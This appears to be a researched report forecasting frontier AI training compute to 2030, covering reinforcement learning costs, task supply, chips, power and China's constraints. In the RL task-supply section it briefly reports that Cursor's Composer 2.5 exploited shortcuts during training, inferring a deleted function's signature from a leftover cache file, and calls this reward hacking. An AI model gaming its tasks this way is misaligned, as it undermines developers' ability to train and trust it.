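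Checking a model's attempts mostly uses ordinary processors. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, gives each attempt its own virtual machine with a web browser. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes clusters that each run hundreds of thousands of these machines and can start more than 500 a second.

Generating attempts took about 4.5 times as many FLOP as updating the weights of INTELLECT-2, even though generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. Discarded attempts probably explain much of the difference. Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation's share of compute to rise as tasks get harder and fewer attempts succeed.

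### Power and chips for generation

The machines that generate attempts do not need to exchange data with one another. They send text to the training cluster and occasionally receive new weights, so they can be almost anywhere. For INTELLECT-2, outside contributors supplied these machines and downloaded the weights over the internet. Sending the 62 GB of weights took 14 minutes on average. Each round of training took about 22 minutes, and the generating machines kept working with weights from two or more rounds earlier, so the training chips were rarely idle. The finished model was only slightly better than the one it started from, which had already been trained with a lot of RL. The run is therefore stronger evidence that remote generation is feasible than that it is worthwhile.

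A frontier model's weights are much larger, but each RL update changes few of them, because most adjustments are too small to alter a number stored at 16-bit precision. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 99% of weights often stay the same, and *AReaL-DTE* (2026) measured changes in fewer than 2% of weights on models of 8 billion and 30 billion parameters.

Cursor relied on this to train Composer 2, a trillion-parameter model, with generators in the United States and Europe. It says the changes compressed to a handful of gigabytes. Fireworks AI, which ran the generators, reports a smaller saving in posts collected by PulseAugur, with 1 TB reduced twentyfold and sent in under a minute. Even that requires only about 7 gigabits a second. Epoch AI's hypothetical 23-site pretraining network would need nearly a million times as much bandwidth, for a model about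 70 times larger.

Power at one site therefore matters much less for RL. If generation takes 4.5 times as many chips as updating, a 7 GW campus that did only updates could process the work of more than 30 GW of chips generating outputs elsewhere. All of one leading developer's chips might need about that much power in 2030, so the developer would run out of chips before the campus ran out of power. Pretraining the same model would still be limited by the campus's power or by the fiber between sites.

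Generation can also use chips that are unsuitable for pretraining. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* argues that small weight updates let developers use spare capacity scattered across regions and cloud companies. Fireworks sells this kind of service, but Composer 2 supports the claim. A developer could presumably also use the chips that normally serve its users at quiet times of day.

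The drawback is more demand for high-bandwidth memory, which is already scarce. Chiam and colleagues expect Nvidia's Rubin Ultra to have about four times as much as Rubin. They also say RL is one reason data centers need more ordinary processors for each AI chip.

### The supply of tasks

RL needs tasks that a program can score reliably and that are neither too easy nor too hard. Jaghouar and colleagues collected 285,000 tasks, nine-tenths of them mathematics problems. In an earlier test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the model's scores barely rose until they trained it only on problems it had solved in one to four of eight attempts.

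Tasks also stop being useful as the model improves. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model came to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor added harder ones during the run. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind of task, a model deletes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to restore it. Composer 2.5 sometimes exploited shortcuts, in one case working out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file.

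Such cheating, called reward hacking, is a top concern in Barber and Denain's *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, which draws on interviews with 18 people at AI labs and companies that build these tasks. The interviewees also found it hard to produce more tasks without lowering quality.

The largest runs might need an enormous number. Suppose a developer divides 2e29 FLOP equally between pretraining and RL. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 29 trillion parameters, and generating a token would take 5.8e13 FLOP. Coding agents use 100,000 to 1 million tokens per attempt, according to ZenML's *Building Cursor Composer*. If the model makes 16 attempts of a million tokens at each task, and generation takes 82% of the RL compute as it did for INTELLECT-2, the run could use:

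8.2e28 / (16 × 1 million × 5.8e13) ≈ 90 million tasks

The run would need about 90 million tasks, roughly 300 times as many as Jaghouar and colleagues collected. At an assumed $100 each, the tasks would cost $9 billion, about a third of the run's share of the cost of a 5 GW cluster. At $1,000 each, they would cost several times as much as the computing. The run would need even more tasks if attempts were shorter or the model had fewer active parameters.

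Reusing tasks would reduce the number needed. Cursor never trained Composer 2 on the same task twice, but *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes training that made several passes over about 53,000 problems. Models can also do much of the work of building tasks. Cursor has earlier versions of Composer set up and verify coding environments, and it uses customers' reactions to the deployed model as scores. Automation looks hardest where no program can judge the result, so outside mathematics and programming, tasks are probably the input most likely to run short in RL.

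### Tasks that last for hours

A model that writes 50 tokens a second needs 5.6 hours to write a million tokens, and longer if it runs programs along the way. Extra chips allow more attempts at once but do little to shorten each one. If every update has to wait for six-hour attempts to finish, a 200-day run has time for 800 updates. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues made 7,400 updates, which would take about five years at that pace.

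Developers can avoid most of the wait by training on attempts that began with slightly outdated weights. If the software accepts attempts that began up to k updates ago, then:

minimum time per update = length of an attempt / k

The table shows how many updates fit into 200 days, ignoring the time that the updates themselves take.

| Length of an attempt | Wait for every attempt | Accept attempts up to 8 updates old |
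|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 28,800 | 230,000 |
| 1 hour | 4,800 | 38,400 |
| 6 hours | 800 | 6,400 |
| 1 day | 200 | 1,600 |
| 1 week | 29 | 230 |

Khatri and colleagues found that a limit of eight updates worked best. Generators that ran continuously reached about the same final performance as those that ran in separate batches, but used less compute because fewer chips sat idle. In a test by Jaghouar and colleagues on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, attempts up to four steps old were as good as fresh ones.

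Outdated attempts show what an earlier version of the model would have done, so the software corrects for the difference. The corrections become less reliable as the versions diverge. Jaghouar and colleagues found that a few extreme corrections could make training collapse, particularly in larger models, and that capping the corrections prevented this. Cursor reduces the difference between versions by updating the generators' weights in the middle of an attempt.

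These staleness tests used attempts of at most about 14,000 tokens, so the figure of eight may not hold for tasks that last hours. Developers can also get more from each update by scoring more attempts. Larger batches raise final performance but slow progress at first, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). With both methods, six-hour tasks look manageable in a 200-day run. Week-long tasks would allow so few updates that time could limit RL before power or chips did.

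### What more RL compute buys

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how performance improves with RL compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems that the model solves after C units of compute, R₀ is the share it solved at the start, and A is the ceiling on that share. M is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, ten times M achieves 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times M achieves 99%. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run closely predicted the second half.

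The ceiling on RL performance depends on the training method. For example, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The ceiling also depends on pretraining, since a larger model matched the results of an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. A developer that wants more from RL therefore still has a reason to do a larger pretraining run.

The curve describes one model on one set of problems, so harder tasks might allow further gains. The experiments were also small. At 10% utilization, 100,000 hours on these chips comes to roughly 1e23 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of GPT-6 Astra's total.

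For larger runs, the evidence is mostly OpenAI's published charts. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord infers from them that raising a model's score in a mathematics competition from 20% to 80% takes either 10,000 times as much RL compute or letting the model think for 100 times as long. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that the best method in the Khatri study improved more than twice as steeply as an older one. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently when it was such a small part of the total. The 10,000-fold figure seems too uncertain to use in a forecast for 2030.

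Researchers have also studied how best to divide a training budget between pretraining and RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, for a model of only 20 million parameters, the best RL share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. But in the simplified mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share rises and then falls as the budget grows.

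### The one-time burst of growth

Early reasoning models used little compute for RL. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* cites an estimate of 6e23 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1's RL training, about 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. Khatri and colleagues put the related R1-Zero at only 3.75%. OpenAI could therefore increase RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, released four months apart, without a much larger cluster. The table shows why RL compute could not keep growing at that rate.

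| RL compute as a share of pretraining | Total compute (pretraining = 1) | Growth in total from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8x |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5x |

A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the third row. At that point RL and pretraining each use half of the compute, so RL's share can double only once more. After that, RL compute can grow no faster than the total compute of the largest runs. Some of the rapid progress of 2024 and 2025 came from RL compute growing faster than total compute, and projections should not assume that this will continue to 2030.

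Cursor said in 2026 that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training and RL on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which shows how far the balance can shift away from initial pretraining. If the other 15% is the roughly 6e24 FLOP that Moonshot used for pretraining, the total is about 4e25 FLOP. RL's share is below 85%, because that figure includes further pretraining on code. The total is about a twenty-fifth of GPT-6 Astra's, and the split may be quite different for a developer that does its own pretraining.

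### Whether FLOP is still the right measure

At the midpoints of Epoch AI's utilization ranges, each FLOP of RL takes twice as much chip time as a FLOP of pretraining. A campus that could do 2e29 FLOP of pretraining in 200 days could do only 1.3e29 FLOP in the same time, with the same chips and power, if half of the operations were RL and all of them ran on site.

Two RL runs with the same total compute can also differ greatly. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) recommends reporting how developers divide compute among model size, generation, updates and scoring. That breakdown would still leave out the ordinary processors that run the tasks. It is also harder to tell where an RL run ends. Cursor, for example, keeps training Composer on customers' reactions and releases an improved version several times a day.

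FLOP remains a good measure of pretraining, which is still the part of a run that most needs a very large campus. For RL, chip-hours would be more informative, especially if developers separated hours spent on the main campus from hours spent elsewhere.

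## Different limits for Chinese and American developers

American developers can buy the world's best chips but often struggle to find power for them. Chinese developers have easier access to power but struggle to get advanced chips. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China ahead of the G7 and its partners in energy but far behind them in semiconductors and cloud computing. Chinese developers are therefore likely to run short of chips long before they need a 5 GW campus for a training run.

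### Power in China

China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51 GW, according to a letter that OpenAI sent to the White House in October 2025. Most of the Chinese additions were solar and wind, but even if the new plants ran at only a fifth of their capacity, they would supply 86 GW on average. American data centers still use more electricity than Chinese ones. *The Weakest Link*, by the advocacy group ARI, puts their consumption in 2024 at 184 to 231 TWh, compared with 140 TWh in China.

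Chinese AI chips need only a little of this new supply, even though they are inefficient. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that uses 170 MW of IT power for computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s. That is about 2,100 watts per H100 equivalent, two and a half times as much as at Colossus 2. At that rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 1.9 GW.

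### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will sell 5.9 million, equivalent to about 23 million H100s. In these terms, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and it reaches only 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also puts the figure at 4% in 2026 and forecasts a fall to 2% in 2027.

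The next table divides the 1.5 million chips by the source of their memory. The last column counts a 910C as 0.76 H100e and a 950 as 0.5.

| Chip | Memory | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese, but not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

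Half of the chips are 950PRs, which have no HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth than generating answers. It is probably poorly suited to large training runs, so Huawei's output of chips suited to training is closer to 500,000 H100e. The smuggling figures are speculative because Epoch AI infers them from unexplained revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory.

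### Why the bottleneck moves from memory to performance

Export controls limit both the number of chips Huawei can make and their speed. The controls on HBM, which took effect in January 2025, limit the number. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before then, but Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei will then depend on smuggling and on two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and the smaller XMC, which have only begun to increase production.

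Export controls on lithography limit the speed of Chinese chips. Without EUV machines, SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has to print fine patterns with older equipment and several exposures per layer. Its densest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Huawei can compensate by using larger dies or putting more of them in each chip, but larger dies are more likely to contain a defect.

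Epoch AI separates the two effects by comparing Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73x | 11x |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7x | 9x |
| Total computing power (the product) | About 200x | About 100x |

Memory accounts for most of the gap in 2026. By 2028, CXMT should be devoting 100,000 wafers a month to HBM, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025, while Nvidia will have moved on to much faster chips. Memory and performance per chip will then contribute about equally to the gap, with performance per chip increasingly important. The 2028 figures depend on how much memory Nvidia puts in its Rubin Ultra chip, which could have anywhere from 192 GB to 1 TB.

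With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Ten times as much smuggled HBM would raise Huawei's output to about 11 million, but it would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. Measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, Huawei's share in 2028 would be 3.2%. Chinese developers should therefore be less disadvantaged in the generation stage of RL than in pretraining.

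### Linking more chips together

Huawei compensates for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its new SuperPoD links 8,192 chips in one high-speed system, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. One SuperPoD of Ascend 950s has about the same peak speed as 1,600 of Nvidia's B300s.

All 72 chips in Nvidia's rack can exchange data at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot build such a network for thousands of chips, so it connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in a SuperPoD. Data traveling between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested. The design works best when software can keep most communication between neighboring chips, or when messages are very small, as in some mixture-of-experts models. Huawei has not published measurements of how fast distant chips can communicate. Using more chips also requires more power and optical equipment.

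Huawei's software also holds Chinese developers back. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Chips are also in short supply, which linking more of them together does not fix. Huawei has put off selling AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeds its supply, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

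### Horinger and Colossus 2

In November, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Horinger had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. They used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate each building's power, then worked out which chips Huawei was selling about four months before that building opened. They arrived at 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. The 90% interval for total capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e.

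Colossus 2 has kept growing, and Epoch AI's late-November figure of 1.475 million H100e would put Horinger at 5.5% of its computing power. The gap is about twice as wide for 8-bit training because the 910C has no built-in support for the usual 8-bit format. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. A fourth building at Horinger should open in December, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will have 141,000 H100e in early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion is due to have 3.7 million.

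One developer using the whole Horinger site for 200 days, at 16-bit precision and 30% utilization, could already complete a training run of about 4e26 FLOP. That is nearly as large as Grok 4's training run and much larger than any that a Chinese company has disclosed.

### Licensed, smuggled and rented chips

The US government licenses some sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an older chip with the same peak speed as the H100. According to IFP, a US think tank, officials must refuse a license if the order would take chips away from American customers. Between December 2025 and May 2026, they approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If each were worth one H100e, they would roughly equal Huawei's output for 2026. But the records list them as approved and not shipped.

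China's government also has to approve imports. The first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August, and each company must keep most of its allowance of up to 100,000 chips outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these older chips to China in its latest quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that is only about 80,000 chips.

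Smuggling has probably supplied more. CNAS, another think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. SemiAnalysis now estimates that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have reached the country, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That could be 0.9 million to 1.8 million H100e, depending on the type of chip and whether the figure includes cooling.

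Renting has been the easiest way for Chinese companies to get the newest chips, because a company that could not legally buy a chip could still use it in a foreign data center. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100e of US compute, probably near the low end. It also cites analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk, who estimate about 1 million, which would add at least 80% to China's other computing power.

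A US rule of November 19, 2026 is meant to close this route by treating remote access to powerful AI chips as an export. Chinese companies now need a license to rent large blocks of restricted chips abroad, and cloud companies have until February 17, 2027 to get licenses for existing customers or cut them off. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers have delayed or canceled since the rule came out. It expects Chinese developers to move training back to China and serve users from data centers abroad. That would make Chinese chips more important for the largest runs.

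### Spending and models trained on Chinese chips

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* surveyed 13 Chinese companies and forecasts that their AI capex will double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), compared with about $800 billion in the United States. It forecasts $193 billion for 2027. Rhodium Group says chip shortages have held this spending back, but cash is also getting tighter. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had combined free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026.

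Chinese developers also get less computing for their money. Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100e. At $50 billion per gigawatt, a site as efficient as Colossus 2 would cost about $42,000 per H100e.

More than 90% of notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, but that is changing. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If those chips were as fast as the 910C, they could perform about 1e26 FLOP in 100 days. Moonshot used roughly 6e24 FLOP to pretrain Kimi K2.5, which is about as large, so Meituan's claim is plausible in terms of computing power.

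Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, has finished a 1 GW data center that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*. At Horinger's efficiency, filling it would take 370,000 to 480,000 H100e, or around half of Huawei's output for 2026. DeepSeek plans a site in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. Both companies will probably have more trouble getting chips than they had getting power and buildings.

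### The largest Chinese run by 2030

Epoch AI projects that Huawei will make 0.88 million H100e in 2026 and about 1 million in 2028, and that it could make 12 million to 18 million in 2030 on optimistic assumptions about memory. If Huawei makes 0.4 million in 2027 and 2 million to 4 million in 2029, its total for 2026 through 2029 would be 4.3 million to 6.3 million. Epoch AI expects Huawei to get about 70% of CXMT's HBM, so dividing Huawei's total by 0.7 gives a rough total of 6 million to 9 million for all Chinese designers.

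China's smuggled and rented foreign chips add up to an estimated 1.6 million to 2.8 million H100e, or around 5% of the chips running worldwide in late 2026. If China kept that share, it would have another 13 million to 24 million by the end of 2029. This assumes that the November rule fails or that the US government grants many licenses.

The table divides the chips in the same proportions as section six did for an American developer. It assumes 8-bit numbers, and it assumes 30% utilization instead of the 40% used elsewhere because Huawei's software is weaker.

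| | Chinese chips only | With foreign access |
|---|---|---|
| All chips | 6–9 million H100e | 19–33 million |
| One developer's fifth | 1.2–1.8 million | 3.8–6.6 million |
| Not serving users | 0.6–0.9 million | 1.9–3.3 million |
| Available for the run | 150,000–600,000 | 480,000–2.2 million |
| 200-day run | 2e27–6e27 FLOP | 5e27–2e28 FLOP |

With domestic chips alone, the largest Chinese run would be two to six times as large as GPT-6 Astra and about a fiftieth as large as the largest run an American developer could do in 2030. Access to foreign chips would narrow the gap to roughly 15-fold. Power would not limit the Chinese run, since even 600,000 H100-equivalents would need 1.3 GW at Horinger's efficiency.

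The government could change this by giving a third of all Chinese-made chips to one national project. The project would have 2 million to 3 million H100e, enough for 2e28 to 3e28 FLOP. It would need 4 to 6 GW of power, or less if later Ascend chips were more efficient. It would also have to make chips from several designers work together or rely mostly on Huawei's.

### The case for faster growth in China

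Some analysts think forecasts like these underrate Chinese production. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's capacity for advanced logic at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. An Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 square millimeters each, and a wafer holds around 140 dies. If half of them work, each wafer yields enough for 35 chips, and SMIC's 2026 capacity could make 25 million chips a year. SMIC has many other customers, but a tenth of that capacity could make 2.5 million chips, well above Huawei's actual output. A breakthrough in Chinese HBM, or a design that needs less of it, could therefore raise production quickly.

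Huawei may also improve its chips faster than expected. It presented an accelerated roadmap in September (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*), and chip scarcity gives Chinese developers a strong reason to help fix Huawei's software. From 2030, Huawei plans to stack two layers of logic in its AI chips, which would fit in more transistors without EUV. But Nvidia is expected to stack denser dies two years earlier, and Huawei has so far tried the method only on small phone chips, which are much easier to make and cool.

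These arguments make the domestic estimate uncertain by several times in either direction. But even ten times as many Chinese chips would not change the comparison for 2030, since they would allow a run of only 2e28 to 6e28 FLOP, compared with 9e28 to 3e29 for an American developer. The longer-term case is more persuasive. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* argues that China could overtake the United States in computing power after 2030 if it learns to make EUV machines while American developers run short of electricity.

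## Published projections and the order in which the limits bind

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each input would allow by 2030. It concluded that a run of 2e29 FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. Power would bind first, followed by chips.

| Input | Supply by 2030 | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 1e28–3e29 FLOP |
| Power at several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2e28–2e30 |
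| Chips | 20–400 million H100e | 1e29–5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28–2e32 |
| Latency | Up to nine months of sequential updates | 3e30–1e32 |

The historical trend leads to the same number. The largest runs of 2024 took about 5e25 FLOP, and six years of growth at 4x a year would bring them to 2e29. Epoch AI's result therefore means the trend could continue until 2030, but with little margin. For a single site, 2e29 FLOP is near the top of the range.

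### How Epoch AI combined the ranges

For each uncertain input, Epoch AI guessed a low, middle and high value (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles) and fitted a probability distribution to them. It assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in power supply and growth in chip production, because an investment boom would raise both. It assumed one of −0.7 between run length and improvement in chips, because developers gain less by waiting for better chips when chips improve slowly. If power and chips varied independently, one of them would more often come out low by chance, and the lowest ceiling would tend to be lower.

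The weakest input is the share of computing that goes to one run. Epoch AI reasoned that serving a model takes about as much computing as training it. If training compute quadruples every year, serving last year's model needs only about a fifth of this year's chips, which leaves 80% for the next run. In practice, developers have devoted a smaller share to training runs. OpenAI's final training runs took about 7% of its spending on computing in 2024, and even GPT-4.5 probably used no more than half of OpenAI's chips during its training run.

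Epoch AI left out whether anyone would pay for a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. It did suggest that models like GPT-5 earning more than $20 billion in their first year would be one sign that investors might. That has probably happened, since OpenAI's annualized revenue exceeded $25 billion about six months after GPT-5 came out.

### Other projections for 2030

The most aggressive projection is in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the June 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He extrapolated the growth in training clusters, about tenfold every two years, to a cluster of 100 million H100 equivalents in 2030. It would cost more than $1 trillion and need 100 GW, over a fifth of US electricity production. Aschenbrenner considered power the biggest obstacle but thought natural gas could supply it.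 He estimated that about 1,200 new wells would provide enough fuel and that 40 rigs could drill them in under a year.

That cluster is 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, so at GPT-4's run length and numerical precision it would also perform about 2e29 FLOP. Epoch AI's projection requires less power for the same amount of computation because it assumes a run three times as long, 8-bit numbers, and chips about 2.4 times as efficient as those Aschenbrenner assumed. Together, these assumptions reduce the power required from 100 GW to about 7 GW.

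Several 2025 forecasts start from power or money. TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* cites a projection by RAND, a US research organization, that training could need up to 1 GW in one location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the largest system in 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost about $200 billion and need 9 GW. Epoch AI also arrived at $200 billion in May 2025, with a conservative scenario of $30 billion and an aggressive one of $1 trillion. It lowered its initial figures after finding that the projected runs would together need an unreasonable amount of power.

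Epoch AI projected 1e29 FLOP in its September 2025 report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned. That is half the 2024 figure, but runs growing 4x a year would double in size in six months.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) forecasts training runs for the scenario *AI 2027*. In its projection, a leading developer finishes a run of 4e27 FLOP in February 2026 and one of 2e28 FLOP in March 2027, then trains the same model further until December 2027, doubling the total.

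The table converts the 2030 figures to a 200-day run with 8-bit numbers, 40% utilization and 2030 chips. The conversion for the $200 billion cluster uses an assumed $40 billion of computing equipment per gigawatt of IT power.

| Projection | Figure | As a 200-day run | Main limit | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, June 2024 | 100 million H100e | 1.4e30 FLOP | Power | Clusters keep growing about 3x a year |
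| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2e29 FLOP | 2e29 | Power, then chips | Developers are willing to pay |
| RAND, early 2025 | 8 GW at one site | 2.6e29 | Power | Training compute stays on trend |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, April 2025 | 9 GW | 3e29 | Power | Trends in cluster size continue |
| Dean, April 2025 | 4e28 FLOP by the end of 2027 | Not for 2030 | Packaging and memory | One developer gets 15–20% of the world's computing |
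| Epoch AI, May 2025 | $200 billion cluster | 2e29 | Power and chips | Training compute grows 4.6x a year |
| Epoch AI, September 2025 | 1e29 FLOP | 1e29 | Investment | Investors expect AI to pay off |

Five of the six projections for 2030 fall between 1e29 and 3e29 FLOP. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because three come from Epoch AI and the other two extend similar trends. Evidence from 2026 on chip sales and campus construction is more independent, and it suggests almost the same range, 9e28 to 3e29 FLOP, for an American developer using one campus.

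### How the forecasts have done so far

Forecasts of clusters and chips have been more accurate than forecasts of training runs. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness projected that the largest cluster of 2026 would have 1 million H100e and use 1 GW. In late November, Colossus 2 had 1.475 million H100e and 1.25 GW of IT power. Aschenbrenner's forecast of total AI investment in 2026, about $500 billion, was too low by almost half.

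Aschenbrenner's forecast of 10 million H100e and 10 GW in 2028 looks much too high. The largest sites in Epoch AI's June data were a campus in Cedar Rapids, due to have 3.5 million H100e in November 2027, and Hyperion, due to have 3.7 million in January 2028. Developers could still start a larger site, but they would have to build it unusually fast.

RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025) projected a 1 GW site, which arrived about two years early, though nobody has disclosed a training run that used that much power. The paper also predicted that all AI data centers together would need 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compared the world's AI power capacity in January 2026 to New York State's peak demand, which is roughly 30 GW. From there, capacity would need to grow only 1.5x a year to reach 68 GW by the end of 2027. The 2030 figure looks too high,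 because the chips likely to be sold by the end of 2029 would need perhaps 110 to 200 GW, or somewhat more if many are older models.

Dean predicted that the world would have 18 million H100e by the end of 2025 and 40 million a year later. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025 and should reach about 50 million by the end of 2026. But the 4e27 FLOP run that Dean predicted did not appear in February 2026, when the largest known run was Grok 4 at 5e26. Dean had assumed that a leading developer would use 40% of its computing to train a single model. That assumption alone could explain most of the error, since 40% is about six times the share that OpenAI used for final runs in 2024.

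Dean also expected enough wafers through 2027, but capacity on TSMC's 3-nanometer process was already short in 2026. The forecast of total wafer use was reasonable, but it did not show the shortage in the newer generation of chips because it combined two generations.

Epoch AI's 2024 projection has held up well. It started at 5e25 FLOP and grew 4x a year, which put the largest run at about 9e26 FLOP by September 2026, close to GPT-6 Astra's total. Astra is behind schedule only if the projection starts from GPT-4, because growth had already slowed by 2024. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether any run would reach 1e27 FLOP before June 2027. Astra fell just short of that threshold more than eight months before the deadline.

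The conservative scenario from May 2025 is already out of date. It projected that the largest cluster would cost $30 billion in 2030, but at $40 billion per gigawatt, the computing equipment at Colossus 2 would cost about $50 billion.

### Rival answers to what binds first

Patel thinks the main bottleneck keeps moving. Packaging was scarcest at first, then power and data centers. In 2026 the bottleneck moved to memory and logic wafers, and he expects it to move to EUV machines by 2028 or 2029. The order follows from how long each kind of supply takes to expand. Amazon has built data centers in as little as eight months, while a chip factory takes two to three years. For a while, AI companies could also take over factory capacity from phones and PCs, but Patel thinks they have now taken most of what they can. That seems overstated, since consumer devices still used more than half of all memory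 in early 2026.

Google's experience supports Patel's view that chips have become harder to get than power. In 2025 Google asked TSMC for more capacity to make TPUs, and TSMC replied that it was sold out and could offer perhaps 5% to 10% more for 2026. Google had too few TPUs to fill its data centers and had to install large numbers of Nvidia chips instead. Few companies have more money than Google, yet it could not quickly solve the shortage by paying more.

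Patel's answer conflicts less with Epoch AI's than it appears to, because Patel is explaining what limits the computing that the whole industry adds in a year, while Epoch AI was estimating the largest single training run. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants to add a gigawatt a week in 2030, which would take about a quarter of the 200 GW of chips that Patel thinks EUV machines could support. One training run needs perhaps 5 to 10 GW in total. A shortage of EUV machines could therefore slow the industry without preventing one developer from filling a data center campus with chips. In 2024 Epoch AI itself thought power would be easier to expand than chip production, because the energy industry is less concentrated and has added 100 GW before.

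*AI in 2030* treats investment as the main uncertainty, because developers must pay for a cluster years before they know what its models will earn. The financing deals of 2026 suggest that money is not yet the limit for the leading developers, but it could quickly become the limit if revenue fell short of investors' expectations.

OpenAI and Anthropic may also become unable to keep increasing their share of the world's chips, according to Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts of power capacity in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its capacity will grow 2.5x a year from 2025, down from 3x a year before.

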